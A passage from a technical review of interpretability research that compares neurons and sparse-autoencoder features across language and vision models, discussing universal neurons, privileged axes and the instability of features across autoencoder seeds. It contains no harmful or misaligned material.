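The researchers then tried to predict each neuron in one network from a weighted combination of neurons in the other, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. In the first layer, predicting one neuron took an average of 4.7 neurons, and the penalty raised the error from 0.170 to 0.235. In the second layer, it took an average of 2.5 neurons, and the error rose only from 0.372 to 0.392. When they clustered neurons by these weights, they found small groups whose neurons predicted one another, such as a group with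 four neurons from each network.

Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share low-dimensional subspaces but use different basis vectors within them, so each network divides the same information among its neurons differently. The evidence comes from the first two layers. In layers 3 to 5, the errors were 0.43 to 0.48 even without a penalty, close to the error of about 0.5 under the heaviest penalty. The researchers couldn't tell whether those layers really differ or whether their fitting procedure had failed. Later work has compared shared subspaces more directly.

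### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues brought this approach to language models and added a null baseline. They used five versions each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, trained from different random seeds. They assumed that changing the seed is the smallest possible change to a training run, so the amount of matching they found should be a rough upper limit for models that also differ in size or data. For every neuron in one model, they searched all layers of each of the other four for the neuron whose activations correlated most with its own over 100 million tokens.

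For the baseline, they repeated the search after replacing each layer's neurons with random mixtures of those neurons. They did this by multiplying the layer's activations by a random matrix, which works approximately like a rotation. The mixtures hold the same information as the neurons, and since there are equally many of them, the baseline also accounts for the luck of a large search. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is the difference between the results of the two searches, averaged over the other four models:

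$$\text{excess}_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}\left(r_{im} - b_{im}\right)$$

Here $r_{im}$ is the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in model $m$, and $b_{im}$ is its highest correlation with any of the mixtures of that model's neurons. If a neuron's correlations with its best partners average 0.8 and its baseline is 0.2, its excess is 0.6.

Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5. They found that 1.23 percent of neurons were universal in GPT-2 medium, 1.26 percent in Pythia-160M (a small model from another family) and 4.16 percent in GPT-2 small. They also give the GPT-2 medium result as 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or 1.27 percent, a negligible difference.

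One explanation Gurnee and colleagues offer for the higher share of universal neurons in GPT-2 small is that larger models have fewer of them. But Pythia-160M also has a low share, and it is much closer in size to GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) than to GPT-2 medium (355 million), which suggests that size doesn't fully explain the difference. They leave the question open, since answering it would take larger models trained from several seeds.

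A neuron with a close match in one of the other models usually had one in all of them. For universal neurons, the correlation with the best match was on average only 0.105 higher in the model with the strongest match than in the model with the weakest. Matched neurons also tended to lie at similar depths, although the search covered every layer.

### What universal neurons respond to

Most universal neurons are inactive on most inputs and respond strongly to a few. Their activity before the nonlinearity is strongly skewed, as expected of a neuron that detects a single specific feature. The activity of other neurons roughly follows a bell curve, as a sum of many unrelated influences would. Universal neurons also tend to have large weights. Training penalised large weights, so Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that these neurons are important to the model.

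Many universal neurons have a simple description. The most common type responds to one particular word or part of a word. For 18 of the alphabet's 26 letters, a universal neuron responds most strongly to the letter and more weakly to tokens that start with it. Another neuron is active when the previous token contains a comma. Some track a token's position in the text, and others respond to negation, plurals, medical writing, or places in Canada or Japan.

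Gurnee and colleagues also classified neurons by their effect on the model's output. Some neurons in late layers raise the probability of a set of related tokens, such as years, and others lower it. The suppressing neurons are most active when a token from their set is about to appear, perhaps because they correct overconfident predictions. A few neurons barely change the ranking of possible next tokens but raise or lower the model's confidence.

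Many universal neurons do nearly the same job, so the number of universal neurons isn't the number of shared concepts. In GPT-2 medium, 105 of them respond to the marker at the start of a text. Judging by their weights, few are exact duplicates. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that near-duplicates may respond to the same common features but different rare ones. The same could be true of matched neurons in different models, because their high correlation mostly reflects the inputs that make up most of their activity.

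### How much depends on the threshold

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no principled threshold" for calling a neuron universal. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tried three thresholds on five GPT-2 small models at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training. These are the percentages of neurons that passed:

| Training steps | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
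|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 makes the share nearly five times as large, a much bigger change than training produced between steps 100,000 and 300,000. The figures also aren't directly comparable with the 4.16 percent of Gurnee and colleagues, because Nandan and colleagues used 5 million tokens instead of 100 million and calculated the excess for each pair of models instead of averaging it over four.

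A fixed threshold also treats neurons unequally. The excess measures how much better neurons match than random mixtures do, so it can't be larger than 1 minus the baseline. In a layer of 1,024 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, a neuron's best correlation with random mixtures is only about 0.1, so an exact copy passes easily. But if one pattern dominates a layer, almost every mixture contains a lot of it. A neuron that carries this pattern could have a baseline above 0.5 and would then fail the test even if every other model had a perfect copy of it.

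### Persistence and ablation

Nandan and colleagues found that most universal neurons were already present at the first checkpoint. They had no earlier checkpoints, so they couldn't determine when these neurons formed. Over 80 percent of them were still universal at the next checkpoint. The figure was above 90 percent in the last two layers, while the middle layers were less stable.

Nandan and colleagues also tested whether the models depend on universal neurons, by setting the neurons' outputs to zero and measuring the change in the predicted next-token probabilities. Removing all universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, with the largest effect in the first layer. Removing all the other neurons, about 95 percent of those in the feed-forward layers, changed the predictions very little. This second result is surprising and needs independent confirmation. Universal neurons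 have large weights, so removing one takes away more output, which may explain part of the difference. The test also shows only that a neuron matters in its own model, not whether its partner in another model plays the same role.

Both GPT-2 studies used models with at most a few hundred million parameters. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) extends neuron matching to much larger language models, including a comparison of Pythia-12B, Qwen2.5-14B and OPT-13B. These models differ in architecture and training data as well as seed, so the comparison doesn't show what share of neurons would recur if only the seed changed in a model of this size.

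### Evidence that neuron axes are still special

If only a few percent of neurons recur, a layer's neurons may be no better than any other set of axes. Khosla and Williams tested this by gradually rotating one of two layers and recalculating the soft matching score. They drew a random rotation $Q$ and applied a fraction of it, $Q^\alpha$, where $\alpha = 0$ leaves the neurons unchanged and $\alpha = 1$ applies the full rotation. CKA stays the same throughout. The matching score should also stay about the same if the neuron axes are arbitrary, and fall if separate training runs tend to arrive at similar neurons.

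The score fell steadily in both early and late layers of their image classifiers. This held for ResNet20 networks with different seeds, for ResNet20 against another architecture (VGG16), and for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The score probably fell because nonlinear functions such as ReLU act on each neuron separately. Yamins and Nayebi's theorem that some neurons must match relies on the same property.

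Researchers call axes privileged if they have this kind of special status. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) asked whether the brain's axes are privileged too. According to de Varda and colleagues, they found that they are, because the original axes of vision and hearing networks, and of the brain's sensory areas, align better across systems than randomly rotated ones.

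De Varda and colleagues applied the rotation test to the residual streams of 12 language models, where no nonlinearity acts on single axes, so the argument from ReLU doesn't apply. They paired Pythia-160M with each of the other models and with a second copy trained from a different seed, using 627 sentences as the probe set. The average correlation between matched axes was 0.27 before a random rotation and 0.25 after it. The difference of 0.021 is small, but the correlation was higher with the original axes in all 12 pairs.

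This qualifies the earlier point that there is no reason to expect a residual-stream axis to mean anything. The effect is close to zero in untrained models and grows during training, so the models mostly learn it. De Varda and colleagues suspect that Adam, the standard training algorithm, causes it by scaling each weight's update separately. They also searched for the rotation that gives the best match between models, and found that the original axes match far less well. Most of the structure the models share in the residual stream therefore doesn't lie along single axes.

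Brown, Vyas and Bansal concluded in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) that networks "do not converge to a unique basis." This is compatible with the rotation results, because a network's axes can be better than random ones without being the same in every network.

The rotation test result is also compatible with the low shares of universal neurons in GPT-2. The test averages the advantage over all axes, whereas the share counts only neurons with a large advantage. An average of 0.021 could arise if 2.1 percent of axes had perfect copies that no mixture resembled and the rest had no advantage. It could also arise if every axis had an advantage of 0.021, and then none would count as universal. Because the average is the same in both cases, a claim about shared neurons needs the whole distribution of correlations.

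### Neurons that recur across very different vision models

Networks built for different tasks can also have matching neurons. In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) produced images with a generative network and looked for neurons in other vision models that respond to the same parts of those images as neurons in the generative network. They compared activations on 1,600 generated images and kept a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five nearest neighbours. A "Rosetta neuron" is a set of one neuron from the generative network and one such partner from every other model. The researchers then grouped sets that respond to nearly the same thing, such as edges or faces.

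Requiring matches to be mutual prevents a few neurons from being matched with all the others. But this standard is relative, so the most similar pair of neurons in any two networks always passes, however dissimilar the two are. The number of pairs therefore needs a null baseline too. Using the matches provides more convincing evidence. Dravid and colleagues used them to guide the generative network towards a given picture, and it could then turn sketches and cartoons into similar realistic images. This would be hard if the matched neurons had no visual content in common.

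### What an unmatched neuron leaves open

A low share of matched neurons could mean that two models have learned different concepts, but a neuron can also go unmatched for several other reasons.

A concept that one neuron represents in one model may be spread over many neurons in another. Elhage and colleagues point out that a privileged basis makes features more likely to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. Polysemantic neurons also make matching harder, because responses to unrelated features lower the correlation between neurons that share a feature. Suppose a neuron in one model responds to commas and dog names, and a neuron in another responds to commas and chemical formulas. If the three features are independent and contribute equal variance, the correlation is 0.5. Its excess over any positive baseline is then below the threshold for a universal neuron, even though both neurons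 respond to commas.

A concept may also be represented outside the neurons. Gurnee and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find neurons for a token's position, because the model could store that information in its position embedding (a vector added to each token at the start). If one model used neurons for this and another relied on the embedding alone, a comparison of feed-forward neurons would miss a property that both models represent. Comparisons restricted to corresponding layers, like those of Li and colleagues, also miss matching neurons one layer earlier or later.

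Matches also depend on the probe set. A collection of ordinary sentences may hardly activate a neuron that detects a rare programming error. The neuron's correlations then depend on its weak responses to other text, which may differ between models even if both detect the error equally well.

An unmatched neuron is therefore good evidence only that no single neuron in the other model behaves like it on that probe set. Gurnee and colleagues see the low shares of matched neurons they found as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. They suggest repeating the experiment on a dictionary of features with more entries than the layer has neurons, since those entries are more likely to correspond to what the model represents.

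## Matching dictionary features trained separately on each model

Several groups have matched dictionary features instead of neurons, much as Gurnee and colleagues suggested. They do this mainly because a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) describe such neurons as a roadblock to understanding networks. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Its responses to the first three would lower its correlation with a neuron in another model that responds only to Korean text. If SAEs separate the four kinds of text into different features, the two models'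 Korean features can match at a correlation near 1.

SAEs also provide units to compare when neurons are hard to match across models. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared a transformer with Mamba, a language model that has no attention heads and carries information forward in a running state. Mamba has hardly any counterpart to a transformer's feed-forward neurons, but training an SAE requires only activation vectors, so the researchers could train one on every layer of both models.

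### From two dictionaries to a list of pairs

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, report that Bricken and colleagues also correlated individual features across two one-layer models and found pairs that are active on the same concepts. Later studies extended this procedure to larger models.

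The researcher trains a separate SAE on a layer of each model, runs both models on the same tokens, and correlates the two sets of dictionary-feature activations in the same way as neuron activations. As with neurons, the researcher must also decide whether several features may share a partner and how high a correlation must be to count as a match.

Chance matches are a particular problem for rarely active features. If two features are each active on ten tokens of a long text, always at the same strength, and share one of those tokens by accident, their correlation is about 0.1. If each is active on only one token and it happens to be the same one, their correlation is exactly 1. With hundreds of thousands of candidates, a rare feature can easily have such a match by chance, so the probe set must be long enough for rare features to be active many times.

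Decoder directions can't replace activations in this search because each model has its own coordinates. Their dot product isn't defined when the models' directions have different numbers of dimensions, as in Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304, and the larger Gemma-2-9B, which has 3,584.

Correlating activations also requires both models to divide the text into the same tokens. If one tokenizer splits a word into two pieces and the other into three, the rows of the two tables do not correspond. Averaging activations over whole words would make the rows correspond but obscure any feature that responds to part of a word. Lan and colleagues compared only models with the same tokenizer. They also tried pairing features by meaning alone, which worked for some examples but not consistently.

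Comparing only models that share a tokenizer probably makes matches more likely. Many dictionary features respond to one particular token, and models with different tokenizers don't have all the same tokens. Models that share a tokenizer also often come from the same developer or share training data.

### Pythia and Mamba

Wang and colleagues compared Pythia-160M, a transformer with 12 layers, with Mamba-130M, which has 24. Both models use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same text, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of architecture. They trained SAEs with 24,576 features on the residual stream after every layer. For each of Pythia's 294,912 features, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the most correlated feature over one million tokens, which required computing about 174 billion correlations.

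They ran two further comparisons to show how high a correlation one could reasonably expect. One replaced Mamba with a Pythia model trained from a different seed. The other kept the original Pythia model and changed only the SAE's seed.

| Pythia-160M compared with | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|
| The same model, new SAEs | 0.806 |
| Pythia with another model seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.681 |
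| Random SAE (null baseline) | under 0.196 |
| Mamba-130M, neurons instead of features | 0.291 |
| Null baseline for neurons | 0.078 |

The mean for a different architecture is only 0.044 lower than for another seed of the same model. The true gap may be slightly larger, because Mamba's extra layers offer twice as many candidates for matching. The largest drop, from a perfect 1 to 0.806, comes from the SAEs and occurs even when the model stays the same.

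For a null baseline, Wang and colleagues replaced Mamba's SAE with a random one that had the same number of features and the same sparsity, then again picked the best partner for every Pythia feature. They did this 16 times and estimated that the mean would exceed 0.196 less than 1 percent of the time. The matches with Mamba are therefore far better than a search over this many sparse features would produce by chance. But the random SAE is untrained, so this baseline doesn't show how many matches would appear if an SAE were trained on a model that had learned nothing.

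Even after subtracting the baselines, features match much better than neurons, with a score of at least 0.48 for features against 0.21 for neurons. More than 55 percent of features had a match above 0.7, and more than a quarter had one above 0.95, while fewer than 15 percent of neurons had one above 0.4. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparing neurons across models is uninformative. The test puts neurons at a disadvantage, though, because the Mamba activations they used aren't a close equivalent of Pythia's neurons. Li and colleagues found many good neuron matches in the first layers of image networks with identical architectures.

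Wang and colleagues also subtracted each feature's best correlation in the second Pythia model from its best correlation in Mamba. The difference was smaller than 0.05 for more than 60 percent of features, and they interpret these features as common to both architectures. This interpretation is too generous, because a feature that matches equally badly in both models, for example with a correlation of 0.15 in each, also has a difference of zero.

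Matched features tend to lie at the same relative depth. For instance, the best match for a feature in layer 4 of Pythia is most likely to be near layer 8 of Mamba.

### Simple features match best

The best-matched features usually respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark, digit or word ending. Wang and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate the complexity of features from the examples that activated them most strongly, and simpler features generally had higher correlations. The two models' features for the phrase "more or less" have a correlation of 0.83, while a pair that responds to books, treatises and similar works has a correlation of about 0.36. Features whose best match had a correlation below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable.

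A modest correlation is therefore hard to interpret. Two features might both respond to titles of works, but one might be most active on hymns and the other on biographies, so their strengths would differ from example to example. Wang and colleagues couldn't distinguish such pairs from features that really differ, so they failed to identify any feature specific to one architecture. With a correlation threshold of 0.7, mostly simple features would count as shared, which might wrongly suggest that models share features for commas but not for abstract subjects.

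The correlations also depend on choices unrelated to the models' concepts. The next table gives the mean best correlation under several changes to the experiment.

| Setting | Mamba | Other Pythia model | Same Pythia, new SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| Sparsity penalty doubled | 0.720 | 0.766 | 0.833 |
| Dictionary size doubled | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
| TopK SAEs | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
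| Computer code as data | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

The three comparisons always rank in the same order, but doubling the sparsity penalty raises Mamba's score by 0.039, nearly as much as the gap between its score and that of another Pythia model. An average correlation of 0.68 is hard to interpret without comparing it to the other columns.

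Match scores also depend on which model the search starts from. Mamba's features had closer matches in Pythia (0.74) than Pythia's had in Mamba (0.68), which Wang and colleagues attribute to Mamba's larger share of simple, early-layer features. For RWKV, a hybrid of a transformer and an older recurrent design, the mean was 0.61 starting from Pythia and 0.49 in reverse. Searching in only one direction can therefore miss much of the difference between two models.

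### Whether matched features are arranged alike

Lan and colleagues also tested whether matched features have similar positions relative to one another. They paired features by activation, then collected the decoder directions in a matrix for each model, with matched features in corresponding rows. They compared the matrices using SVCCA and RSA, the whole-layer scores described earlier, with features in place of inputs. RSA here measures whether two features far apart in one model have partners far apart in the other. Because both scores ignore rotation, the models' different coordinates don't prevent the comparison.

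Before scoring, they removed pairs with a correlation below 0.1 and features whose top examples included punctuation, spaces or padding. They also required both features in a pair to have a word in common among their five most strongly activating tokens. Finally, they removed pairs in which several features shared a partner. This typically left about 20 percent of the pairs.

| Models and layers | Pairs kept | SVCCA | RSA |
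|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version, layer 12 | about 50% | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B layer 11, Gemma-2-9B layer 21 | 10 to 30% | 0.70 | 0.195 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 7% | 0.3 | not given |

Randomly re-pairing the features gave SVCCA scores below 0.01 in both Gemma comparisons. Middle layers generally had the highest scores, and layer 0 was not significantly similar to any layer.

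An SVCCA score of 0.70 means that a linear map relates the main directions in the two sets of features fairly well. SVCCA ignores much of the stretching that changes distances between features. RSA compares those distances, and its score of 0.195 means that they agree only weakly. This may be partly because most feature directions in a wide layer are nearly perpendicular. Perpendicular directions of length 1 are all 1.41 apart, so RSA has only small differences to compare.

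In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. SVCCA was about 0.35 in early layers and reached 0.73 between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one. RSA peaked at 0.22. These results agree with those of Lan and colleagues for the same two models, but the studies are only partly independent evidence because they share a method and both rely on ready-made SAEs.

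The results also show that features can match well without being arranged similarly in the two models. The average correlation between matched features was highest, at 0.70 before filtering, between layer 22 of the smaller model and layer 39 of the larger one. Yet layer 39 had an average SVCCA score of only 0.374, well below the scores of the middle layers. Which layers appear most alike therefore depends on whether one measures the correlation between matched features or the similarity of their arrangement.

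A tool that adds a feature's direction to a layer of the 2B model would need a map from 2,304 dimensions to 3,584 before it could be used on the 9B model, and the result doesn't guarantee that the feature would have the same effect after mapping. Son and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that researchers could build interpretability tools on the 2B model and use them unchanged on the 9B model.

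### The problem of selecting first and scoring afterwards

Lan and colleagues score only pairs that they have already selected for similar activity. They select pairs using activations on text but score them using decoder directions, so the selection doesn't guarantee a high score. They report that a set of pairs with a mean correlation of about 0.6 can have an SVCCA score as low as 0.03.

The steps aren't fully independent either. Suppose an SAE rebuilds a layer of model $A$ as $h_A = \sum_i z_i d_i$, and a linear map $W$ turns that layer into a layer of model $B$. Then

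$$h_B = h_A W = \sum_i z_i\,(d_i W)$$

so a dictionary with the same activations $z_i$ and the directions $d_i W$ rebuilds the layer of $B$. If the map loses no information, CCA gives these two sets of directions a perfect score, whatever the features are. A high SVCCA score for matched features may therefore reveal little more than that a linear map fits the two layers, which regression could have shown without any SAEs.

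For their null baseline, both studies keep the selected features and randomly re-pair them, without repeating the search for highly correlated partners. A score above this baseline shows that the chosen pairing carries some information about how the features are arranged, but not whether the arrangement is more similar than one would expect from the matching activity alone.

Lan and colleagues also compare each group of features about one subject with randomly chosen groups of the same size. This second baseline doesn't repeat the selection by correlation either. They propose a better test for future work, in which the comparison groups would also consist of highly correlated pairs.

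The baseline for a subject group can depend heavily on its number of features. For 228 features about time in two Pythia models, shuffled pairs had an average SVCCA score of 0.05, but for 24 features about emotions the average was 0.15. A linear map fits a few points more easily than many. The emotion features still scored 0.83, far above their baseline. But some of them may have little to do with emotions. Lan and colleagues found them by keyword, and "free" was one of the two most common keywords in the smaller model's group.

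Selection also means that the score describes only the pairs that were kept. If two dictionaries shared 20 percent of their features in exactly the same arrangement and had nothing else in common, a perfect filter would keep that 20 percent and the score would be 1, the same as for two identical dictionaries. An SVCCA score of 0.70 for a fifth of the features therefore doesn't measure the similarity of the two full feature spaces, and the share of pairs kept should be reported with it.

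The filters can change the score considerably. For two SAEs on one small model trained on children's stories, removing features active on full stops and padding raised the score from 0.73 to 0.94, while removing features for randomly chosen tokens had no effect. Lan and colleagues reasonably explain that a feature most active on an exclamation mark may carry information about the words before it, such as a name in one model and food in another. But they also justify the filter partly by the higher scores it produces, which makes those scores a less independent test.

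One of their checks does repeat the whole selection process. They randomised all of Pythia-70M's weights except its embeddings, trained SAEs on the randomised model, and matched these with SAEs trained on the original. Only about 1 percent of pairs passed the filters, and both scores were very low. This is the most useful baseline in the study because earlier research found that SAEs trained on untrained transformers also produce interpretable features, mostly for single tokens.

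The contrast is smaller than it first appears, because Lan and colleagues trained the SAEs for this check on far less text than the ready-made ones. With such SAEs, they kept only 2 to 4 percent of pairs even when comparing trained models, so the 1 percent should be compared with that range rather than with the usual 20 percent.

The short probe sets are another weakness. For the Pythia models, Lan and colleagues used 30,000 tokens and SAEs with 32,768 features. In the Pythia-70M dictionaries, 16 features are active on each token, so the average feature is active on about 15 tokens of the probe set, and many must be active on fewer. Some matches between rare features could rest on one or two shared tokens. A repeat with 90,000 tokens gave broadly similar scores, which suggests that chance matches don't explain the main result. Wang and colleagues' million tokens are still a safer basis for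 judging individual pairs.

### Matched activity and matched use

A high correlation shows that two features are active on the same inputs, but it doesn't show how either model uses its feature. For example, both models might have a feature for French text, but one might use it to make French words more likely while the other uses it mainly to choose punctuation.

Wang and colleagues' study of induction shows how models can differ in this way. Induction is the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If token B followed token A earlier in a text and A appears again, the model predicts B. In a transformer, one attention head records at the position of B that the previous token was A. When A reappears, another head finds that position and copies B.

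To find the steps in Mamba, Wang and colleagues replaced some of its internal activations with ones from an altered text and measured how much worse it predicted B. Layer 17 mattered most. Mamba also joins information about A and B and retrieves it when A returns, but it stores the combined information in its running state one token later, at the token after B. Wang and colleagues call this the same algorithm with an "off-by-one" difference, whose purpose they don't know. They traced components such as the running state rather than the matched dictionary features, so they didn't establish whether any matched pair of features has the same role in both models.

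Testing that would require intervening on the features. A researcher could switch off each member of a matched pair in its own model and compare the changes in next-token probabilities. If removing a Korean feature made Korean words less likely in one model and had no effect in the other, the two features would still match by activation, but the models would use them differently.

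## How much disagreement comes from the dictionary and not the model

Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model, with the same data but different seeds, won't contain all the same features. This mismatch comes from the SAEs, since the model is the same. The share of features that recur therefore shows roughly how many matches to expect between two models that represent exactly the same things. Wang and colleagues included this control in their comparison of Pythia and Mamba, and other researchers have since studied it separately.

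### One model compared with itself

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only their initial weights. Because all the SAEs were trained on the same model, they could match features by direction instead of by activation. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines the inputs that activate it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction.

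Paulo and Belrose found the best one-to-one matching separately for the encoder directions and the decoder directions. They call a feature shared if it has the same partner in both matchings and the cosine between the partners' directions is at least 0.7 in both. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Random directions in a layer with hundreds of neurons almost never have a cosine that high, so the null baseline is close to zero.

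Two SAEs with 131,000 entries each, trained from different seeds on the same feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features. The figure for a 32,768-entry SAE on Pythia-160M is less certain. The researchers' group, EleutherAI, reported 53 percent in an earlier blog post, but the published paper gives 42 percent under the same definition.

Strict matching doesn't explain this disagreement. The cosine similarities form two clusters, one high and one low, and the threshold of 0.7 excludes over 99 percent of the features whose encoder and decoder matchings differ. Letting several features share a partner barely changed the result.

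Training more SAEs reduces the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of the features in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. The trend suggests that some features would remain unmatched no matter how many SAEs were trained.

Many of the unmatched features are interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature, then tested whether it could use the description to tell which texts activate the feature. Guessing would score 0.5. One feature responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responds to short groups of characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two is only 0.10. Features that recurred in more SAEs had better descriptions on average, but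 a clear description doesn't show that a feature would reappear in another training run.

The share also falls when the SAE has a larger dictionary or more active entries per input, and it rises with longer training. Comparing the same two models can therefore give a lower share of matches with large dictionaries than with small ones.

### Splitting and absorption

One reason for mismatches is feature splitting, where one dictionary has a single broad feature and another has several narrow ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with separate features for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". A different SAE might have a single feature for both.

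Suppose one dictionary has a broad feature that is rare and has the same strength whenever it is active, and another dictionary splits it evenly into two narrower features. Each narrower feature has a correlation of about 0.71 with the broad one. If the split is 90 to 10, the correlations are about 0.95 and 0.32. One-to-one matching can pair the broad feature with only one of the two narrower features, so the other goes unmatched even though both dictionaries represent the same property.

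Absorption is harder to notice. In an SAE on Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that activates on most tokens that start with "S" but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" activates instead, and its decoder direction contains some of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off the "short" feature impaired the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction.

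The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. Two separate dictionary entries reconstruct it with a penalty of $2\alpha$. A single entry pointing along the sum reconstructs it equally well with a strength of 1.41, so the penalty is only $1.41\alpha$. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another.

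Two SAEs can absorb different words. Suppose each has a "starts with S" feature, but three words are missing from the first and three other words from the second. The simplest encoder for the first is the "starts with S" direction minus the directions of its three missing words:

$$e = s - w_1 - w_2 - w_3, \qquad e' = s - w_4 - w_5 - w_6$$

If all these directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the cosine between $e$ and $e'$ is 0.25. The features would fail Paulo and Belrose's test even if their decoder directions were identical. If the six words are rare, though, the features' activations would still correlate strongly, so matching by activation would be more likely to pair them.

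Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. But absorption probably isn't the main reason that features change with the SAE's seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that sparser SAEs and longer training increase absorption but also increase the share of features that recur across seeds. They attribute these changes between seeds to the training objective, which has many different solutions that are about equally good.

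### No dictionary size is the right one

Dictionary size also affects which features are found. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones trained on the same layer of GPT-2. If adding a feature improved the reconstruction, the smaller dictionary had been missing that information. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already represented something similar, which was now counted twice.

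A dictionary with 1,536 entries had 657 features without a close counterpart in a dictionary with 768 entries. One of these features responds to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to the nearest directions in the smaller dictionary is only about 0.3. A researcher who used a larger dictionary for one model than for another could easily mistake features like this for concepts that only the first model has learned.

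Larger dictionaries can also combine features instead of adding new ones. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six entries, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger dictionary might have nine entries, one for each combination, and use only one. Both dictionaries can describe every coloured shape perfectly, but if all nine combinations are equally common, the correlation between "blue" and "blue square" is 0.5, and no entry in either dictionary matches an entry in the other more closely.

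Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a 49,152-entry dictionary. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that include science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The second SAE's features explain only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions, so the breakdown is far from complete, but it is still good evidence that many entries in a large dictionary aren't basic units. If one model's dictionary has an Einstein entry and the other's has only the parts, both models could represent Einstein equally well.

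The features that don't recur may also matter less than you would expect from how many there are. Gerasimov and colleagues found that each one has little effect on its own and that they lie in subspaces that do recur.

### Raising consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, reply that much of this instability is avoidable. They want researchers to report how consistent an SAE is across seeds alongside its sparsity and reconstruction error. Their measure, PW-MCC, is the average cosine between decoder directions under the best one-to-one matching, ignoring sign. For dictionaries $A$ and $A'$ with $d$ entries each,

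$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,A') = \frac{1}{d}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{|\langle a_i,\,a'_{\pi(i)}\rangle|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert a'_{\pi(i)}\rVert}$$

where $\pi$ assigns each entry of $A$ a different partner in $A'$.

TopK SAEs with 16,384 entries on Pythia-160M reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80. That is the mean cosine similarity between matched features, so it can't be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's 42 percent, which is the share of features that recurred. A mean of 0.80 could come from 60 percent of pairs with a cosine of 1 and 40 percent with 0.5, or from every pair having a cosine of 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, 60 percent of features would match in the first case and 100 percent in the second. Song and colleagues also chose the settings for each type of SAE that gave the highest PW-MCC, so a ready-made SAE may score lower.

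The average also hides large differences between common and rare features:

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54.1 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54.1 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Rare features are therefore the least reliable evidence that one model has a concept and another lacks it. The cosine similarity between paired features seems to track meaning. A language model rated the similarity of their descriptions at 8.28 out of 10 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58, and at 1.71 for pairs below about 0.11.

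Song and colleagues also argue from theory that only one TopK SAE dictionary fits the data, apart from the order and scale of its entries, if the reconstruction is exact, every combination of $k$ active features gives a distinct activation, and the data contain enough different combinations. They acknowledge that nobody can check the last condition for a real language model.

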